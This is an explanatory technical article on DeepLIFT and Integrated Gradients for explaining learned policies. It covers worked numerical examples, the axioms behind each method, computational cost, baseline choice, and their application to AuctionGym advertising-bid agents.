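# DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients for explaining learned policies: cost, scaling and the choice of baseline

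## Attributing a policy's decision to its inputs

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients explain a neural network's output for a particular input. Both compare that input with a reference input and divide the difference in output among the input's features, giving each feature a score for its contribution. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* and tried it on handwritten digits and simulated DNA. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and applied it to image, text and chemistry networks. Those networks classified inputs or predicted a property, but both methods also apply to networks that choose actions, such as one that decides how much to bid for an advertising slot.

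A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a distribution over actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The policy is often a neural network. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the network approximates the best possible policy.

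A neural network is a long formula made of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs earn good rewards. Anyone can compute the trained network's output, but an engineer who prints out every weight may still have no idea why one bid came out at nine cents and the next at four.

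### Where the plain gradient fails

The obvious method to try is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when one input feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. It takes little compute, because the software that trains a network already computes gradients by working backwards from the output through the layers.

A linear formula has a constant gradient. If the output is 3a − 2b, the gradient is 3 for a and −2 for b, and multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value fully accounts for the output. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect these products to debug linear models. A network's gradient changes with its input, which complicates the seemingly reasonable step of using it in the same way.

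Sundararajan and colleagues show the failure with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x when x is below 1, so its slope there is 1. When x is above 1, the ReLU returns 0, and f(x) stays at 1 with a slope of 0. If x moves from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the whole rise should be attributed to x because nothing else changed. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so multiplying it by x gives an attribution of 0. Using the gradient at x = 0 instead gives a rise of 2, twice the actual rise, because it applies a slope of 1 over the whole distance of 2.

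This is called saturation, and it also occurs in models without ReLUs. Any model that outputs a probability has to flatten out near 0 and 1, so an input that has moved the estimate close to certainty will have a gradient close to 0 there, however much it contributed.

Changing the input and watching the output can fail in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network with two inputs whose output stops rising once the inputs add up to 1. If both inputs equal 1, setting either one to 0 does not change the output, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

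### Attribution, baseline, completeness

The gradient contains no record of where the input started, so Sundararajan and colleagues include a starting point in their definition of attribution. Take a function F that represents the network, an input x with n features, and a second input x′, the baseline. An attribution is a list of n numbers, a₁ to aₙ, in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the output F(x), relative to x′. F has to return a single number. Many policy networks return several, so the user first has to pick one or combine them into one quantity, such as the bid.

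The baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the "reference", is a complete input that represents the absence of whatever might have caused the output. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. A network needs a number for every feature, so somebody has to decide which number counts as "absent". For a picture, a black image is the natural choice.

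Both papers then ask that the scores add up. The attributions should sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness, or "summation-to-delta" in the DeepLIFT paper. In the one-input example, the right-hand side is f(2) − f(0) = 1 − 0 = 1, so the single feature must have an attribution of exactly 1. Completeness therefore rules out using the gradient at the input, which is 0 and gives no credit to the only feature that changed. It also rules out multiplying the gradient at the baseline by the distance to the input, which gives 2.

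Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check on the attributions, and they think it matters most when people use the network's output as a quantity and not only to pick the top label. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums, which are the same kind of quantity as a bid.

Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, however. In the two-input network, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, the output rises by 1. Scores of ½ and ½ satisfy completeness, but so do 1 and 0, or 5 and −4. A method therefore needs further rules to divide the total between the inputs, and two complete methods can disagree. The total also depends on the baseline. In the one-input network, the output is already 1 at x′ = 1 and doesn't change as the input rises to 2. Moving the baseline from 0 to 1 therefore changes the correct attribution to 0, even though the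 network and the input are the same.

### Bidding agents in AuctionGym

Websites sell the chance to show an advertisement in real-time auctions, billions of times a day. Olivier Jeunen, Sean Murphy and Ben Allison built AuctionGym, a simulator of these auctions. It includes first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid, and second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. They presented it at a workshop in 2022 and at the KDD data-mining conference in 2023, under the title *Off-Policy Learning-to-Bid with AuctionGym*. The code is in Amazon Science's *AuctionGym* (2022).

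There are good reasons to simulate auctions. Patard, Pla and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynamAuction* that logs from real auctions reflect only the decisions of the bidding policy running at the time, which makes it hard to judge a different policy from them, and that live experiments are slow, costly and risky. A simulator also helps research on explanations, because whoever runs it knows the rule that generated the outcomes and can check whether the features with high scores are the ones that mattered.

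Chrysopoulos (2023), in *Explaining AuctionGym Policies with Gradient Based Attribution Algorithms*, an MSc thesis at the University of Edinburgh, applied DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and a variant called DeepSHAP to agents trained in the AuctionGym simulator. In each round of his set-up, the simulator draws a context vector, a list of numbers that describes the advertising opportunity, with each number drawn from its own normal distribution. It then offers the opportunity to some of the agents. Each agent has a private catalogue of advertisements, and each advertisement has a fixed value that the agent earns if the user converts, for example by clicking or buying. The agent estimates each advertisement's probability of conversion, multiplies it by the advertisement's value, and picks the advertisement with the highest product.

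Suppose one advertisement is worth 200 cents per conversion and the agent estimates a 5% chance of one, for an expected value of 10 cents. Another is worth 50 cents with a 30% chance, for 15 cents. The agent picks the 50-cent advertisement and then has to choose a bid. Chrysopoulos used only first-price auctions, where an agent that bids the full 15 cents gains nothing on average even when it wins. So the agent bids less, which is called shading, by multiplying the expected value by a factor it chooses between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.6, it bids 9 cents and expects to gain 6 if it wins. A lower factor would mean more profit per win but fewer wins.

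Two separate models determine the bid. A logistic regression (a weighted sum of the context features, mapped to the range from 0 to 1) estimates conversion probabilities. The policy network then receives only the value of the chosen advertisement and its estimated conversion probability, and returns the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve from which the agent draws its shading factor. Because the context features don't reach the policy network directly, Chrysopoulos had to join the two models into one function from context to bid to explain a bid in terms of the context. The step between the models, picking the best advertisement, has no usable gradient and needed a workaround.

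Bids in AuctionGym are easy to explain in one respect, because each can be understood from the current auction alone. Patard and colleagues observe that the value of an opportunity depends only on the current context, so earlier wins don't affect it. This makes the problem a contextual bandit. An agent that has to plan ahead might instead make a move for a reason that lies many steps in the future.

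Chrysopoulos varied the number of context features (5, 10, 20, 40 and 50) and kept most of the set-up fixed. Each simulation had three agents, two of which bid in any given auction. He always hid 20% of the context from the agents, reasoning that real advertisers also work with incomplete information. Training ran for 50 iterations of 10,000 auctions each, and the agents updated their policies only at the end of each iteration. He then saved the trained models, generated new auctions with the same simulation parameters, and computed attributions on those.

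This small study is a single MSc thesis, without peer review, and each setting has only three agents. The agents in a simulation compete with one another, so they are not independent repetitions. Chrysopoulos reports that some drew favourable auction parameters, won often and trained well, while others rarely won and learned less. The project also had a close connection to the simulator, since he thanks Ben Allison as his supervisor, a name that also appears on the AuctionGym paper. A difference of a few points between two methods should therefore carry very little weight until stronger evidence supports it, though none of this makes the results wrong.

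### From one decision to the whole policy

An attribution explains one output at one input, so it is a local explanation of the agent's decision in a single state. A global explanation describes how the policy behaves overall. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) draws the same distinction for policies that choose medical treatment. Both are useful in that setting, because a doctor treating a patient wants to understand a particular recommendation, while a hospital deciding whether to use the policy wants to know what it generally relies on.

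There are several ways to get a global explanation. One is to train a simpler, more readable policy that imitates the original, usually with some loss of performance. Another, which the sepsis paper uses, is to shuffle one feature's values across many observations and measure how much the policy's choices change. With attribution methods, the natural approach is to average local explanations over many states. Chrysopoulos did this with inputs drawn at random from a simulator, so no single auction was of interest in itself.

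Averaging signed attributions can hide a feature's influence. Suppose a feature adds 6 cents to the bid in one auction and subtracts 6 cents in the next. Its average attribution is 0, although it moved the bid by 6 cents both times. Chrysopoulos averaged absolute values because his contexts came from symmetric distributions, where such pairs are very common. The final score therefore measures how strongly a feature moves the bid but doesn't show in which direction. He also rescaled each auction's attributions before averaging. Because of completeness, an auction whose bid is far from the baseline bid has large attributions, and without rescaling a few such auctions would dominate the average.

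A method's running time matters for global explanations, which repeat the calculation thousands of times for every agent and every setting. For a single decision, hardly anyone would care whether an explanation takes a hundredth of a second or half a second. Five context sizes with three agents each make 15 policies, and 10,000 auctions per policy require 150,000 attributions with one baseline. Chrysopoulos reports that 10,000 examples take about ten seconds with DeepLIFT and about an hour with Integrated Gradients. The first question is how much of that gap comes from the methods themselves and how much from the way he ran them.

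An auction has no equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for image networks. Zero is an ordinary value for a feature that varies around zero, and the average context may not resemble any opportunity an agent would treat as neutral. If changing the baseline can change a score from 1 to 0 in a network with a single input, it could plausibly affect the ranking of 50 features more than switching between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients does. It is also unclear how far any of this applies to learned policies in general, because their decisions often include a discrete choice between options, such as the choice of advertisement here, and the methods were designed for networks without one.

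## How each method computes its scores

Part of the gap between ten seconds and an hour comes from the arithmetic itself. DeepLIFT compares the network at two points, the baseline and the input, while Integrated Gradients needs the gradient at many points along the line between them. A network small enough to work by hand shows the difference. It has two inputs, a hidden layer of two ReLU units, and an output that adds the two units:

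h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

F = h₁ + h₂

The input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). F is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so each method's scores for x₁ and x₂ must add up to 3.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline and then on the input, and records how much each unit's value changes. In this table, z₁ and z₂ are the sums fed into the two ReLUs.

| Quantity | At the baseline | At the input | Change |
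|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| h₁ = ReLU(z₁) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| z₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ = ReLU(z₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F = h₁ + h₂ | 0 | 3 | 3 |

It then works backwards from the output, using a quantity that Shrikumar and colleagues call the multiplier. The multiplier from a unit x to a later unit t is the contribution of x to the change in t, divided by the change in x:

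m(x → t) = C(x → t) / Δx

Here Δx is the change in x between baseline and input, and C(x → t) is the share of Δt that DeepLIFT attributes to x. A multiplier is a slope, like a gradient, but taken over the whole step from baseline to input instead of an infinitely small one.

Multipliers also combine across layers the way gradients do. If xᵢ affects t through several units y₁, y₂ and so on, the chain rule for multipliers takes the product along each route and adds the products:

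m(xᵢ → t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → t)

This keeps the scores complete. If the contributions to each yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ, and the contributions of the yⱼ add up to Δt, the contributions of the inputs also add up to Δt. DeepLIFT therefore needs rules only for a unit and its direct inputs, and a single backward pass combines the results into scores for the network's inputs.

The Linear rule applies to weighted sums. If y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the constant b is the same in both runs and cancels, leaving Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ. Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is its weight wᵢ.

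The Rescale rule covers functions of a single number, such as the ReLU. With y = f(x), nothing but x can have caused the change in y, so x gets all of it:

m(x → y) = Δy / Δx

In the example, the multiplier through the first ReLU is 2/3 and through the second it is 1. The input x₁ enters both sums with weight 1, so its multiplier to F is 2/3 + 1 = 5/3. Since x₁ moved by 2, its score is 10/3. The input x₂ enters z₂ with weight −1, so its multiplier is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Since x₂ moved by 1, its score is −1/3. The two scores add up to 3.

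The same rules give the correct score for the saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). When x goes from 0 to 2, the sum 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. The two minus signs cancel, and x gets a score of ½ × 2 = 1. In the two-input network whose output stops rising once the inputs add up to 1, each input gets ½.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe another fault of the gradient that these rules avoid. The unit ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0 up to x = 10, where its gradient jumps from 0 to 1. At x = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives x a score of 10.1 and the constant a score of −10. With a baseline of 0, the Rescale rule uses a multiplier of 0.1/10.1 and gives x a score of 0.1.

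Rescale divides by Δx, which is numerically unstable when a unit's input barely changes. As Δx shrinks, the ratio Δy/Δx approaches the ordinary gradient, so DeepLIFT can use the gradient instead. Captum, Meta's open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch, does this when the change is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰. An input feature that equals its baseline value always gets a score of 0, because the last step multiplies by the feature's change.

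Captum implements DeepLIFT with a small change to ordinary backpropagation. It stacks the input and the baseline into one batch, runs the batch forward, and then runs a backward pass in which it replaces the gradient at every nonlinearity with Δy/Δx. Linear layers need no change because their gradients are already their weights.

### When contributions cancel

Rescale gives everything that enters a ReLU the same multiplier, whether it pushed the sum up or down. Shrikumar and colleagues show where this goes wrong with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

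min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The sum inside the ReLU falls from 0 to −2 and the ReLU stays at 0, so its multiplier is 0 and x₁ gets the whole output of 1. But if x₂ had stayed at 0, the output would also have been 0, and Shrikumar and colleagues call it misleading to give x₂ a score of 0. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores of 1 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same input and don't object to these scores. They call x₁ the critical variable and find the choice between 1 and 0 and an even split "somewhat subjective".

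The RevealCancel rule produces the even split. It sorts the contributions to a unit's input by sign, into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻, and then asks what each part does to the output with and without the other. Writing x⁰ for the unit's input at the baseline, the rule is:

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

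The positive part then has the multiplier Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and the negative part Δy⁻/Δx⁻. In the example, x₁ raises the sum by 1 and x₂ lowers it by 3. If the increase comes first, it raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1. If it comes after the decrease, it moves the sum from −3 to −2 and the output stays at 0. The average effect of the increase is ½, and the same calculation gives −½ for the decrease. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x₁, so x₁ scores 1 − ½ = ½ and x₂ scores −(−½) = ½.

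The Linear rule needs one addition to keep the positive and negative parts separate. A hidden unit's two parts can cancel, as with +3 and −3, so that its total change is 0. Giving the unit a multiplier of 0 would be consistent with completeness but would lose both parts. In this case, the rule instead assigns half of the unit's weight to the positive part of the next unit and half to the negative part.

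RevealCancel can give a score the opposite sign from Rescale. In the worked network both inputs increase z₁, so the first ReLU still gives 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. At the second ReLU, x₁ contributes +2 to the input and x₂ contributes −1. Rescale leaves these contributions unchanged, while RevealCancel reduces them to 1.5 and −0.5. The total for x₂ therefore changes from −0.33 under Rescale to 0.17 under RevealCancel, and the total for x₁ falls from 3.33 to 2.83.

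Shrikumar and colleagues present RevealCancel as a better approximation of Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature switches from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over every order in which the features can switch. Here the output is 0 at (0, 1) and 3 at (2, 0), so switching x₂ changes nothing in either order. The Shapley value is therefore 0 for x₂ and 3 for x₁. RevealCancel's scores are closer to these values than Rescale's, but neither method matches them.

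Rescale is still useful where small effects on a unit are only noise. If a unit stays inactive because it received no relevant input, Rescale assigns its inputs scores of zero, whereas RevealCancel may assign them nonzero scores for the effects they would have had without each other. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues got worse results when they replaced RevealCancel with Rescale. On simulated DNA, they got less noise by using Rescale in the early layers that detect patterns and RevealCancel in the layer that combines them.

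Most PyTorch users never choose between the Rescale and RevealCancel rules. According to its reference page, Captum's *DeepLift* supports only Rescale, with RevealCancel to be added later. PyHealth, a library for healthcare models, also uses the Rescale multiplier. A comparison of "DeepLIFT" with Integrated Gradients run on such code therefore covers only Rescale, and the advantages that Shrikumar and colleagues report for RevealCancel don't apply to it.

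The original rules also don't cover products of two quantities that both change, such as a bid in AuctionGym, which is an expected value times a shading factor. Captum's current code computes each factor's score as its own change times the average of the other factor's two values. Suppose the expected value goes from 10 to 15 cents and the shading factor from 0.5 to 0.6, so that the bid rises from 5 to 9 cents. The expected value gets 5 × 0.55 = 2.75 cents and the shading factor gets 0.1 × 12.5 = 1.25 cents, which add up to the 4-cent rise. Multiplying each change by the plain gradient at the input would give 3 and 1.5 cents, half a cent too much in total.

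### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients ignores the hidden units and looks only at the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs. It takes that gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages it, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α gives the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Averaging the gradient along the line solves the saturation problem because the line also passes through the region where the output is still rising.

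In the worked network, the point at position α is (2α, α). This gives z₁ = 3α − 1, so the first ReLU is off for the first third of the line and on for the rest. The second ReLU is on throughout. The gradient for x₁ is 1 in the first third and 2 afterwards, an average of 5/3. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x₁ a score of 10/3. The gradient for x₂ is −1 in the first third and 0 afterwards, an average of −1/3. The distance is 1, so the score for x₂ is also −1/3.

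These scores are the same as those from DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. In a network with one hidden layer and a plain sum at the output, each ReLU's average slope along the line equals its multiplier, but in deeper networks the two can differ.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write g(α) for the output at position α on the line. When α increases a little, every feature moves in proportion to its own distance, so the slope of g is:

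g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the scores. The function has to be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere on the line. ReLU networks usually meet this condition because the line crosses their kinks at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception, max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The two features are equal at every point on the line, so the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on it and the scores are undefined.

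For a real network nobody solves the integral exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over m evenly spaced steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With four steps, the worked network gives:

| Position α | Point | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.5, 0.25) | 1 | −1 |
| 0.50 | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | (1.5, 0.75) | 2 | 0 |
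| 1.00 | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The scores are 2 × 1.75 = 3.5 and 1 × (−0.25) = −0.25. They add up to 3.25, but the output rose by 3. The error comes from the first ReLU, which is on for two thirds of the line but on at three of the four points.

That difference of 0.25 is the completeness gap. It is a handy check because it takes almost no computation, requiring only the outputs at the input and the baseline, not the exact integral. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with the change in output and to add steps if the two are too far apart. They report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the gap within 5% of the change. In this example, 20 steps reduce it to 0.1, or about 3%.

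Individual scores can be wrong even when the gap between their sum and the change in output is 0. For ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − 1), with an input of (3, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), the exact Integrated Gradients scores are 2 and −2. Approximating them with four steps gives 2.25 and −2.25. These still add up to 0, the true change in output, so the check misses the two offsetting errors.

The points don't have to be evenly spaced. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* also lists Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses the points and their weights so that the result is exact for polynomials up to a certain degree. Captum's *Layer Attribution* methods use it by default, with 50 steps. Captum also reports a completeness gap for DeepLIFT, which has no integration steps. Rescale's sums are exact, so a large gap suggests that the network contains an operation for which the software has no proper DeepLIFT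 rule.

### The axioms and what they prove

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted experiments as a way to choose between attribution methods, because it is hard to tell whether a strange score comes from the model or the method. They instead wrote down properties that any good method should have, which they call axioms, and looked for a method that has them all.

Their sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this in the saturated network. Any complete method passes, because the one feature has to account for the whole change in output. A companion axiom, which later papers call "dummy", requires a score of 0 for any feature that the function doesn't depend on.

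Implementation invariance requires a method to give the same scores to any two networks that produce the same output for every input, whatever their weights. Training can produce different weights for the same function, and an explanation of the function shouldn't depend on which weights were learned. Integrated Gradients satisfies this requirement because the gradient depends only on the function. DeepLIFT's multipliers depend on the hidden units, and Sundararajan and colleagues construct two equivalent networks to which it gives different scores.

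Linearity means that a combined model's scores should be the weighted sum of its component models' scores. For example, if a model's output is 2F + 3G, its scores should be twice the scores for F plus three times those for G. Symmetry means that two features should get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

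Many methods besides Integrated Gradients pass most of these tests. Path methods, as Sundararajan and colleagues call them, add up the gradient times the distance moved along any route from the baseline to the input. All of them are complete. In the worked network, moving x₁ first and x₂ second gives scores of 3 and 0, while the straight line used by Integrated Gradients gives 3.33 and −0.33.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for the straight line in two steps. It first cites a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman, from work on sharing the cost of a joint project, that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance together. It then proves that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry. On any other path, one feature is further along than another for part of the way. One can then build a function that treats the two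 features alike but changes only during that part, and the path gives them unequal scores.

The theorem compares only methods that follow a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that other methods, including the Shapley value, satisfy the same axioms by averaging over several paths. The theorem also takes the baseline as given, and the axioms give no reason to prefer a baseline of zeros to the average input or any other point.

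Both steps also have flaws, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn review the counterexamples and supply repairs. The first step relies on a theorem about sharing costs that doesn't transfer directly to machine-learning models. The repair adds an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls along any path from baseline to input on which each feature moves only towards its final value. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom limits the possible methods to averages of path methods that use such paths, but it doesn't single out one path.

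Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found a gap in the second step. Symmetry only applies to features with equal values, so a method could follow the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others without breaking the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by requiring that scores stay the same when a feature changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If every feature differs from its baseline value, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. All features then have equal values, so symmetry applies to every pair and only the straight line satisfies it. This proves that Integrated Gradients is the only method with both properties among path methods in which no feature reverses direction along the path.

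Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also derive Integrated Gradients from other sets of axioms, one of which shows how much the choice of method depends on taste. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x₁, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value splits the output evenly. They find the proportional split fairer, though one could argue that the inputs are equally necessary because the product is 0 if either is 0. They think it unlikely that a single best method exists, and they treat the more unusual axioms as a guide to when Integrated Gradients is suitable.

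The requirement about units is probably the most practical of these results for explaining a bidding policy. Scores would be useless if they changed when an engineer converted both the inputs and the baseline from cents to dollars.

### Averages over several baselines

Both methods can use several baselines, which helps when no single input represents the absence of a cause. DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT against each baseline in a set and averages the scores for each feature. This is meant to approximate Shapley values, assuming the features are independent. The averages add up to the output for the input being explained minus the average output over the baselines. Captum's version pairs every input with every baseline, so 100 baselines mean 100 DeepLIFT calculations per input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that the approximation is exact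 for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline. The min network is a counterexample, because it has only linear and ReLU layers, yet Rescale gives scores of 1 and 0 where the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Averaging over more baselines doesn't generally remove such errors, because each DeepLIFT calculation can contain its own.

Expected Gradients does the same for Integrated Gradients, with baselines drawn at random from a distribution D, typically the training data. Sarpong and Commey credit it to Erion and colleagues. The score of feature i is an average over both the baseline x′ and the position α on the line:

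EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn evenly between 0 and 1

The distance xᵢ − xᵢ′ stays inside the average because it differs from one baseline to the next. The software can draw a new baseline and a new position for every sample, so it doesn't need to sample the whole line for each baseline. With enough samples, the scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over D, but with only a few they can miss that total because the baselines and positions are random. Captum includes a similar method called Gradient SHAP, which also adds random noise to the input.

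## When the two methods agree and when they differ

DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients gave the same scores on the small worked network. They must agree on any network of that shape, whatever the weights, input and baseline.

### Where they must agree

Take a model that computes one weighted sum and applies one function to it:

F(x) = f(z), with z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Write z′ for the value of the sum at the baseline. In DeepLIFT, the multiplier from feature i to z is wᵢ, and the multiplier from z to the output is the change in f divided by the change in z. The score is therefore:

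Cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × [f(z) − f(z′)] / (z − z′)

For Integrated Gradients, the sum at position α on the line is z′ + α(z − z′), because a weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a straight line. The gradient for feature i at that point is wᵢ times the slope of f, which gives:

IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ f′(z′ + α(z − z′)) dα

The integral is the average slope of f between z′ and z. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, it equals [f(z) − f(z′)] / (z − z′), so the two scores are identical. If z equals z′, DeepLIFT uses the slope f′(z′), and the integral also equals f′(z′). The proof holds for any baseline. It also covers a network with one hidden layer whose output is a sum, since both methods add the scores from each hidden unit.

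A logistic regression is this kind of model, with the sigmoid as f. AuctionGym uses one to estimate conversion probabilities, so Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as DeepLIFT there. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, with no constant, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. From baseline to input, the weighted sum rises from 0 to 1 and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731. The average slope is 0.231, and multiplying it by each weight gives scores of 0.462 and −0.231 under both methods.

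In this example, Integrated Gradients gets the proportions right even with a single step. It uses the slope at the input, 0.197, and gives scores of 0.393 and −0.197. Their total is too small, but the first score is still twice the size of the second because every feature's score uses the same slope. Rescaling the scores afterwards, as Chrysopoulos did, removes the error completely.

That shared slope can mislead someone who compares scores across inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid applied to x₁ + x₂. With an input of (50, 0) and a baseline of zeros, x₁ gets 0.5. With (100, 100), it gets only 0.25, although x₁ has doubled, because the output can't rise above 1 and half of the increase is attributed to x₂. They recommend explaining the sum before the sigmoid instead. This is a trade-off for a bidding agent, since it calculates its bid from the probability, not the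 sum.

The proof also covers more of the bidding pipeline than just the logistic regression. If the agent's chosen advertisement stays the same, its value is constant, and the bid at the average shading factor depends on the context only through one weighted sum, z. The bid is then a function f(z), however many layers the policy network has. Integrated Gradients divides the change in the bid in proportion to wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′). DeepLIFT does the same if its rules are complete, because only z changes and the whole change in the bid must be attributed to it. Apart from numerical error, the methods can differ on such a bid only if the agent chooses another advertisement somewhere between the baseline and the input.

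### Why deeper networks separate them

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the difference to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but not in general for slopes over a finite step. Their formula needs qualifying, because the rule does hold for finite steps in a simple chain with one unit at each stage. If g feeds h and h feeds f, then Δf/Δh × Δh/Δg = Δf/Δg, because Δh cancels. The rule fails when a unit receives input from several hidden units that change at different points along the line.

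*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as a layerwise Integrated Gradients and proves that the two methods coincide within any one layer. DeepLIFT in effect uses a separate straight path for each layer, from that layer's baseline values to its actual values. Integrated Gradients uses a single straight path at the input. As the input moves along this path, hidden units can turn on and off, so their values generally follow a bent path.

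Suppose a route through the network passes through two ReLUs, each on for half of the line from the baseline to the input. If they are on during the same half, the product of their slopes averages ½. If they are on during different halves, it averages 0, because they are never on together. Multiplying their average slopes gives ¼ in both cases. Integrated Gradients averages the product, so its scores reflect whether the ReLUs are on together. DeepLIFT multiplies average slopes that it computes from the endpoints alone, so its scores don't reflect this.

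### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two networks:

F₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

F₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before the inner ReLU. This changes the inner value only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so they compute the same function. In both, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

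| Quantity | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Inner unit fed by x₁ | 0 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| Its multiplier | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sum entering the outer ReLU | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Outer multiplier | 1/2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT score for x₁ | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| DeepLIFT score for x₂ | −1 × 1 × 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |
| Integrated Gradients scores | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

For Integrated Gradients, the point at position α on the line is (3α, α). In both networks, the outer ReLU is off for the first half of the line, where both gradients are 0, and on for the second half, where they are 1 and −1. The gradients therefore average ½ and −½ over the whole line. Multiplying these averages by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5.

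DeepLIFT goes wrong on the second network because the input to the outer ReLU dips below zero between the endpoints. This input starts at 0, falls to −1/3 a third of the way along, then rises to 1. DeepLIFT uses only the endpoint values, 0 and 1, so it treats the unit as if it had been on the whole way. The RevealCancel rule happens to give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, but it also relies on hidden units and doesn't guarantee such agreement in general.

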